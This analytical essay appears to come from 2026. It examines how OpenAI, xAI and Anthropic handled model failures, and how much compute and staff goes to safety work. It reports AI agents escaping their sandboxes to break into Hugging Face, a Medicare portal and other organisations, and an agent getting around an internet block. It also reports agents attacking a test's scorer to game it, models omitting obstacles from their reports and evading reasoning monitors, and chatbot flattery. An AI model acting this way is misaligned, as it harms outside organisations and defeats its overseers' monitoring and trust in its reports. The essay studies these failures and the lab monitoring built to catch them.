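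OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training, Mint reported. The reply had some support, since OpenAI had shelved a model at most a few weeks earlier. But such pauses are compatible with Robinson's claim, which was that the company stops after something has gone wrong.

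His best evidence supports his broader point about a habit of repairing safeguards after they fail better than it supports a case against releasing models early. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, and so did a September incident in which an agent got around a block on internet access during training. A company that never released a model to users could have had both incidents.

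The comparison with aviation also lends some support to trial and error, since airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know from accidents that killed people. Robinson can answer that those deaths are a reason to borrow the lessons instead of repeating the process. The disagreement then depends on whether an AI failure could be impossible to recover from, and how soon. OpenAI's approach will seem sensible to someone who thinks every likely failure is repairable, but not to someone who shares Christiano's fear.

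Better tests before release would narrow the disagreement, but test results are getting harder to trust. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its newest model showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous one. This supports both OpenAI's claim that companies learn most from real use and Robinson's claim that companies do not know enough to release the models.

### One delay or a pattern?

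OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The three largest American labs had all released new flagship models within ten days, about two months after Altman and Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace.

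The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether it behaves as intended. But according to the safety report that thezvi quotes, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model reported its work badly. OpenAI disclosed the new model's weakness itself, but it has not published the shelved model's scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new model was much better or OpenAI had changed its standard for launching.

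The way OpenAI treated models at or near the critical level changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slow the release of Astra | OpenAI staff, under stricter security |
| 3 September | Start releasing GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations first, with full cyber abilities for a small group of testers |
| 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI |
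| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | Businesses and developers, with fewer cyber refusals for a separately approved group |
| Late November | Put GPT-6.2 into everyday ChatGPT | Paying subscribers |

GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* confirms that OpenAI rated the ChatGPT version as critical for cyber capabilities. Less than four months after that rating slowed one model's release, OpenAI was selling a model with the same rating through an ordinary subscription. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as their defenders. That goes a little far, because the version on general sale should refuse many of the requests that approved security teams can make. However, this protection depends on the refusals working, and OpenAI had to adjust them before launch after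 finding that the model had become easier to trick.

The table is consistent with two interpretations. The August delay may have worked, because OpenAI used the time to build safeguards that now let it release such models routinely. Or staff may have got used to a level of danger that alarmed them in the summer.

In the earlier invented example, the safety-minded leader delays a model with a fault in 8 cases out of 10, and the revenue-minded leader does so in 6. Two delays therefore raise the odds that a leader puts safety first by a factor of about 1.8. A single launch despite a fault halves those odds, because the safety-minded leader launches in only 2 cases out of 10 and the revenue-minded one in 4. After two delays and one such launch, an observer is roughly back at the original odds. Whether GPT-6.2 counts as a launch despite a fault depends on how much the omitted obstacles matter.

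Schein thought that people learn fast when they are anxious. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during its most anxious weeks in some time, so the decision may have made a stronger impression on staff than a routine delay would have. It is less clear what they learned. They may have concluded that OpenAI does not release models that exceed their instructions, or that it holds models back when governments and newspapers are paying attention. A delay in a quiet month, with a rival ahead and no recent accident, would help them decide between the two. Unlike outsiders, employees who saw the test results for both models already know whether the model OpenAI released in November would have passed in September.

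## What do staff learn from leaders' reactions to a model failure?

Between April 2025 and September 2026, failures at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic showed staff how their leaders handle bad news. In public, the leaders mostly apologised, blamed software or procedures more than people, stopped some work for a few days or weeks, and promised closer checks. OpenAI's changes after July 2026 went furthest, and one reverses what an on-call engineer must do when an alarm goes off. What staff learned from these reactions is much harder to establish, because few have described it, and most of those who did were already alarmed or had just lost their jobs.

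### Why a crisis teaches so much

People who go through a crisis together remember whatever relieved their anxiety, and they tend to repeat it even when it no longer fits. Schein gives the example of a company that nearly went bankrupt because its products were over-engineered and too expensive. It survived by selling cheaper, lower-quality products. Some years later customers wanted better products again, but the company could not make them because its staff still associated quality with nearly going bankrupt.

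Staff also learn from how the leader treats people during the crisis. Schein tells a story about Tom Watson Jr, who ran IBM. A young executive whose bad decisions had cost the company several million dollars went to Watson's office expecting to be fired. Watson told him that IBM had just spent a couple of million dollars educating him. By contrast, Sam Steinberg, who built a Canadian supermarket chain, punished his young managers in a crisis, and sometimes fired people on impulse, then tried to rehire them when he realised how much he needed them. Schein thought this gradually made the company distrustful, and that good people left as soon as they had a better offer.

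Neither example proves much. Schein passes on the Watson story as something people tell, and people embellish such stories as they retell them. Many capable managers also left Steinberg's company because the founder tolerated poor work from his relatives. But the two men show how differently leaders can react. Ken Olsen of DEC was more like Watson than his outburst at the vice president suggests. He tended to lose his temper when business was good, because he feared complacency. When DEC was in trouble, he punished nobody and told staff that the company would slow its hiring instead of laying people off.

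Watson's example needs care when applied to an AI lab, because he forgave the loss of IBM's own money, whereas an agent that breaks into another organisation harms people who never agreed to take the risk. A leader who only forgives may teach staff that such harm is an acceptable part of learning. It was also obvious who was at fault in Watson's case, but when a model misbehaves, leaders can blame the model, the people who trained it, the person who set up the test or the person who missed the warning. Staff will notice which they choose.

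### Six failures

- GPT-4o, April 2025. An OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them, even when they were angry or about to do something rash.
- Grok, May 2025. xAI's chatbot brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X had asked it about other things.
- Grok, July 2025. The chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler.
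- Medicare, June 2026. An OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public.
- Hugging Face, July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face's servers.
- Anthropic, from April 2026. Three of the company's models broke into three real organisations during tests of the same general kind.

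### How soon did leaders tell people?

| Failure | When it happened | When the company knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | Users noticed; Altman admitted it on 27 April |
| Grok, May | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | Users noticed; xAI explained on 15 May |
| Grok, July | 8 July 2025 | 8 July | Users noticed; xAI explained fully on 12 July |
| Medicare | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister announced it in late September |
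| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |

The chatbot failures happened in front of users, so OpenAI and xAI could not have kept them quiet. How quickly they responded is therefore weak evidence about their leaders, and the break-ins are a better test.

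OpenAI was slow to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it admitted this quickly once it found out. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). This suggests that OpenAI's leaders were not hiding anything at that point. An internal alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

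OpenAI took longer to release the details. Two days after the admission, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August.

The Medicare breach makes that record look worse. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after finding it in a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. So when OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face, its security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least two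 weeks, but OpenAI had not yet told Australia.

There are innocent reasons for the delay. A review of that size will turn up many suspicious cases, and somebody has to check each one. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, so the case may not have looked urgent. The Australian side was slow too. The agency that runs Medicare took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

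OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised rather than use those excuses when he appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That implies his colleagues had been waiting until they knew more. Altman declined to appear. Sending a senior deputy is normal for a company of OpenAI's size, but staff may still have compared Altman's absence with the occasions when he does appear.

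Anthropic announced its break-ins nine days after OpenAI's admission. No outsider had exposed them, which counts in its favour, although confessing is easier after a rival has taken the worst of the publicity. In September it disclosed another case, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The same week, a coalition of AI researchers said it had evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked a popular software service in May.

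### Whom or what did they blame?

OpenAI plainly admitted a bad management decision about GPT-4o in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both favoured an update to the model, but some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts, and it blamed no individual for the mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had recognised the flattery before the launch, but that the company gave more weight to the metrics.

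xAI blamed a person in May and a piece of software in July. In May it announced that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, in breach of company policy. It did not name the person. There was a precedent from February 2025, when Grok's instructions had told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. In July, xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had revived old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Musk added that Grok had been too eager to please its users.

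Each of these explanations may be true. But the May failure involved a subject Musk had often posted about, and in June he complained publicly that Grok was repeating the views of the established media. An engineer at xAI could conclude that it is dangerous to guess what Musk wants, because the company will disown a guess that goes wrong. Another could simply conclude that nobody should change the instructions without a review.

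OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach on several causes. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, that some of the test's tasks may have had no solution, and that it had run the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It also blamed its own handling of early warnings. In late May, a team had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know what the other team had seen in May.

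OpenAI named none of these people and blamed its rules for their decisions. This is close to Watson's approach, at least in public. Olsen's standard would have been harder on the leaders of the July response, since he expected managers to know everything that mattered in their own area. The gentler approach encourages engineers to admit mistakes, since those who expect punishment for a wrong decision will be slower to do so. Its weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI can tell which executive was responsible for a test that ran for three weeks after the alarm.

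No independent investigator examined that part either. Shortly after OpenAI's admission, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders look for the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then invited METR in. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment that autumn much more heavily.

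OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so they could fool it. But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside those dates, so the only account of how OpenAI's people handled them is OpenAI's own. Forlini noted that the company also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

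Anthropic attributed the first three break-ins by its models to badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A configuration mistake is comfortable to admit because it is specific and easy to fix. In September, the company also acknowledged that its models had been willing to do harm to complete a task, according to Hindustan Times. Staff who heard only the first explanation might have thought the problem belonged to whoever set up the tests, but the second made it a problem for everyone who trains the models.

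### What did they stop?

OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it. xAI briefly restricted Grok's replies on X in July 2025, but launched its next model, Grok 4, the following evening. By the time xAI apologized three days later, its engineers had already seen that a serious public failure had not delayed a launch.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was the first time it had stopped any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and only for the newest models that OpenAI meant to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* pointed out that this is narrower than "pause" suggests. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and moved staff to security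 and safety work. Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum".

OpenAI gave two reasons for stopping, and staff could learn something different from each. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also cited Astra, a model that might have reached the critical level for cyber attacks. OpenAI's framework required it to pause at that level. If OpenAI stopped because its framework required it, staff learned that the rules bind even an expensive project. If it stopped because its agents had attacked another company, they learned that accidents have consequences. Eight days later, OpenAI gave both reasons in its post on the incident, listing Hugging Face first.

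A second, broader pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also links the pause to news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the model got online, and announced this on 23 October.

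Anthropic's leaders initially saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These positions are compatible, since a company can stop the dangerous parts of its work without slowing down overall. But the episode would have affected staff on the teams involved much more strongly than colleagues who only read about it.

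OpenAI's security team repaired a service in early July and let testing resume, and the agents got out again within days. The company stopped some training in August, tightened its security and restarted, and in September another model got out. It then stopped, repaired and restarted once more. Schein's over-engineered company is a warning about this pattern. Each remedy relieved the anxiety, and a group that goes through this often enough may come to regard a short pause as the way to deal with an escape, whether or not the repair was good enough. There is reason to doubt this, because the September pause was wider than the August one and ended with a restriction OpenAI has kept.

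### What changed for good?

xAI's promises after the first Grok failure had an early test. In May 2025 it undertook to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees changing them without a review, and to set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Less than eight weeks later the July update went live and stayed in place for 16 hours. Publishing the instructions did help, because outsiders could read that xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

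After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when the only evidence was its testers' judgement. Outsiders cannot check how often anyone has used this power, but some of what leaders told staff next is public. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "code orange". He told staff that a newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a target of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman declared a "code red" less than two months later. However, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that behaviour problems can block a launch, since OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly gave the model's behaviour as the reason.

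OpenAI made more concrete changes after Hugging Face. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during all training and testing in which they use tools, which adds about 20% to the computing that work requires. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has also been writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

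The 30-minute rule is the best example in these cases of a lesson turned into a routine. On 27 June the staff on call did not think they had a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, so they no longer have to decide alone, in the middle of the night, that a suspicion justifies interrupting important research. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and it works only if the monitors classify them correctly.

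Since 1 October OpenAI has trained its frontier models without access to the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an offline copy of web material for agents to practise on. The copy is expensive to maintain, and OpenAI sells agents that browse the web, so its product teams have a reason to want internet access restored. OpenAI says the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not specified what those safeguards would be.

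There is some outside evidence on whether the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involves tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company had concluded from the July incident that isolated computers alone cannot contain highly capable models.

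The Medicare breach also changed OpenAI's practice on disclosure. Kwon promised that the company would notify victims immediately and keep them informed, and said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also supported laws requiring such reports. By 23 October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. That number is alarming, but it is also some evidence that the staff who notify victims adopted the new practice.

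### What staff have said

The fullest inside account comes from three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and another, Mikita Balesni, had worked on it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's safety committees that the inquiry and the summer's work with outside auditors were among their proudest achievements there. They added that the company was still making its rules for such work during the inquiry. So at least two of the people closest to the response thought at the time that their leaders wanted openness with outsiders.

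The three dismissed researchers believed the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the company allowed. Korbak says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied in a post on X that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, 2026). The researchers' account of their colleagues' fear is second-hand, unlike their account of their own experience.

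David Robinson, who resigned around the same time, cited the break-in in his essay against trial and error, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He had probably formed his view before the summer, so the essay is weak evidence of what the company's response taught him.

Other staff expressed alarm without tying it to anything their leaders had done. In July the OpenAI researcher known online as Roon sounded "spooked", in the words of Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter that asked for the means to pace AI development. At Anthropic, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone could hold these views about the technology and still think their chief executive had handled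 the summer well. Hindustan Times also reports that OpenAI researchers spent part of that same September week celebrating on the company's chat system, after OpenAI claimed one of its models had solved a famous math problem.

Nothing comparable is available from xAI's engineers or from the OpenAI staff who let the test run on 27 June, so any lesson they learned has to be inferred from their leaders' actions. The missing evidence about the OpenAI staff on call matters more. Their colleagues probably know how OpenAI treated them, whatever the published report implies. If it treated them as Watson treated his young executive, those colleagues will find it easier to admit mistakes than if it quietly moved them to lesser jobs.

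Schein's story of a bank president suggests why reassurance may not help much after the fact. The president kept telling his staff to think for themselves. When one of them tried to at a meeting of the whole staff, he made some silly mistakes in his presentation and the president laughed at him. The president later apologised and said he had not meant it, but everyone who was there had already decided that he was not serious about delegating. OpenAI's statement that it did not dismiss anyone for speaking out faces the same difficulty, even if it is true.

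Under the 30-minute rule, an engineer will sooner or later stop an expensive training run because of a false alert, and the delay may cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The other people on call will learn from the managers' reaction whether to do the same.

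## How much computing power and how many people does safety work get?

The few figures available suggest that safety work gets a small part of a frontier lab's resources. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and an outside count found that about 3% of the staff of four labs worked on safety. OpenAI once promised a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, but people familiar with the team that was meant to receive it said the team never got close to that. Employees of these labs can see whose experiments run and whose wait, while outsiders mostly get percentages, each measured against a different total.

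### How researchers get compute

A lab orders chips and data centres long in advance, so even a rich company cannot quickly buy more when it runs short, and giving one team more compute usually means giving another less. Researchers depend on compute because they often cannot test an idea without training or running models, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

The Irish Times reported in February 2026 that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits", as researchers do at other large technology companies. People close to the company said that in recent months, executives had often turned down researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little computing power to test their ideas. The teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. One former senior employee recalled feeling like "a second-class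 citizen to the main bets".

This may be consistent with the denial by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Most of the compute could go to long-term research, as he said, and most of that research could concern language models. Chen also mentioned "hundreds of bottom-up projects". At OpenAI, researchers propose projects and executives decide on them, so how much say researchers have depends on how often executives agree, and Chen gave no figure for that.

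Labs can also turn down requests for compute and staff from researchers outside safety teams. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted more of both to study how a model could keep learning after its training. People close to him said that leaders rejected his appeals, and he left in January 2026 after a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model more promising. So when a lab turns down a safety team, its leaders may be protecting their main project's resources from all other teams, though the safety team still doesn't get what it asked for.

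### The promise to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter.

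OpenAI's promise was vaguer than it sounded. In the opening lines, OpenAI seemed to give the compute to the new team, but further down it dedicated the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. It also spread the amount "over the next four years" without explaining how. It did make clear that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe.

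Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work all said that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to requests for comment.

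One source said OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. The last schedule would have fitted OpenAI's plan quite well, because the team was to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it at scale. On that reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024. But the same source said the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, and OpenAI would have been unlikely to close the team in 2024 if it had meant to deliver most of the compute in 2027.

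Leike resigned in May 2024. In posts quoted by CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities and had "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He was describing his own team's experience, so his account is stronger evidence than anonymous reports. It is also milder, since he described occasional shortages while Kahn's sources described repeated refusals.

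The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five told Kahn that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who was soon reinstated. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the problems began with Sutskever's absence, staff could conclude that compute at OpenAI depended on having a powerful ally, and some may have suspected that the team was being punished for his vote. If the team never had enough, staff could conclude that the leaders had probably promised more than they intended to give, or had not worked out how much compute the promise would require.

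Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work about future ones. A leader can sincerely prefer that kind of safety work, and that preference would justify moving compute away from a team set up to study machines that did not yet exist, but not refusing the team's requests while leaving the promise in place.

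### A fixed amount in a growing company

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Because OpenAI kept acquiring more, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk quickly even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* mistakenly described the promise as 20% of the company's total compute, which makes the commitment sound much larger.

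Suppose a company's compute grows 2.5-fold each year. After one year, the original stock is 1/2.5, or 40%, of the total, so a fifth of that stock is 8% of the total. The table continues this calculation for two of the readings Kahn's source mentioned.

| Years after the promise | Total compute (start = 1) | Share if the team has 20% of the original stock throughout | Share if it has 5% of the original stock each year |
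|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 6.25 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

If the company's compute jumps once a year in this way, the team would receive about 3% of all the compute the company used over the four years on the generous reading, and 0.8% on the other. The back-loaded version also gives 0.8%.

A shrinking share of compute does not necessarily mean that a lab has broken its promise. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, and a team that size may not need 2.5 times as much compute every year. But safety researchers usually want to study the newest models, which take more compute to train and run, so a team with a fixed allowance can run fewer experiments on each new generation. Growth in total compute also does not explain the shortfall that Kahn reported, because his sources measured it against the stock of compute in July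 2023.

A lab could avoid this problem by promising a share of whatever compute it has at the time. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that labs give 25% to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where by its estimate safety accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs. The comparison is loose because engineers can identify the parts of a reactor that exist only for safety, while much of a lab's safety research is harder to separate from its other research.

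### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12% in the same week. The two may overlap, since Claude can work on safety too.

The 6% leaves out the chips that serve customers. If, hypothetically, research took half of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have had 3% of the total. The estimate also covers a single week, and one large training run for a new model could lower the percentage without reducing the compute used for safety. Anthropic published the number in an analysis of how to track the pace of AI development and did not claim that 6% was the right amount.

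Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so it had a reason to count generously, which makes a figure as low as 6% more believable. Its leaders could still care about safety, because some safety researchers mainly read a model's outputs, design tests or write policy, and a lab could fund all the good proposals of this kind without using much compute. Outsiders would learn more from the number of safety experiments that Anthropic turned down for lack of chips.

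### Counting people

The labs declined to tell the columnist Parmy Olson how many people worked on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find out. She published the results on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the labs' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373. Glass.ai did not cover Meta.

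The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. According to Mint's full reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the count included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", outsiders who take part in bug bounty schemes (which pay people to report flaws), and safety fellows on temporary contracts. This broad definition inflates the number. But the firm must also have missed employees who have no public profile or do not describe their work in it, and Olson acknowledged that the method gave only a rough approximation.

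OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. xAI did not reply. The objection is reasonable, because a security engineer or a product manager may prevent more harm than someone with "safety" in their title. But a lab that knows the number is too low could easily publish a better one, and the labs' failure to do so is more informative than the estimate. Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the share would still be under 7%.

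A small team can also achieve a great deal. Olson mentions that about a dozen people, in a workforce of roughly 4,000, did most of the protein-folding research that won Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. She offers this as an example of a project that got a lot of publicity but few staff. It also shows that headcount predicts results poorly, at least when a small team has its leaders' backing and enough compute.

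Whether a lab's safety work is gaining or losing resources may reveal more than how much it has now. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. To keep the same share of safety staff, OpenAI would have to increase their number by 78%. A team can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system as able as a person, had left by August 2024. Colleagues who stay may judge how much leaders value the work by whether they replace the people who leave.

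### The cost of monitoring

The wider monitoring that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, is a different use of safety resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to evade the safeguards.

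Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the compute used to run a model rather than adjust it) of the work OpenAI monitors. The overhead varied a good deal between kinds of work. This figure is unrelated to the 20% of 2023 and is not a share of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work took a quarter of all OpenAI's compute, again an invented figure, monitoring would add 5% to the total. According to Constantin, OpenAI told customers it would not charge them for the monitoring, so the company has to find the compute or money elsewhere.

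Some other effects of the episode are harder to measure. OpenAI wrote that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The delays probably mattered more to researchers, who had to move each project to a more secure environment before continuing it.

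OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first. Researchers on every team could see this, and going first is an advantage in a company where people compete for compute. But the decision doesn't necessarily show that leaders value safety. OpenAI needed safety researchers to produce the evidence that would let it restart its largest training run, so leaders who cared only about the restart would also have put safety first.

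Still, monitoring has an advantage over the 2023 promise because its cost rises with the work it covers. A manager who wants to run more agents has to pay for more monitoring, so nobody has to argue for it at a quarterly budget meeting. But monitoring cannot replace the research that Superalignment was supposed to carry out. It catches only bad behaviour that its designers know how to recognise, in models that people can still understand well enough to check.

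### What counts as safety work?

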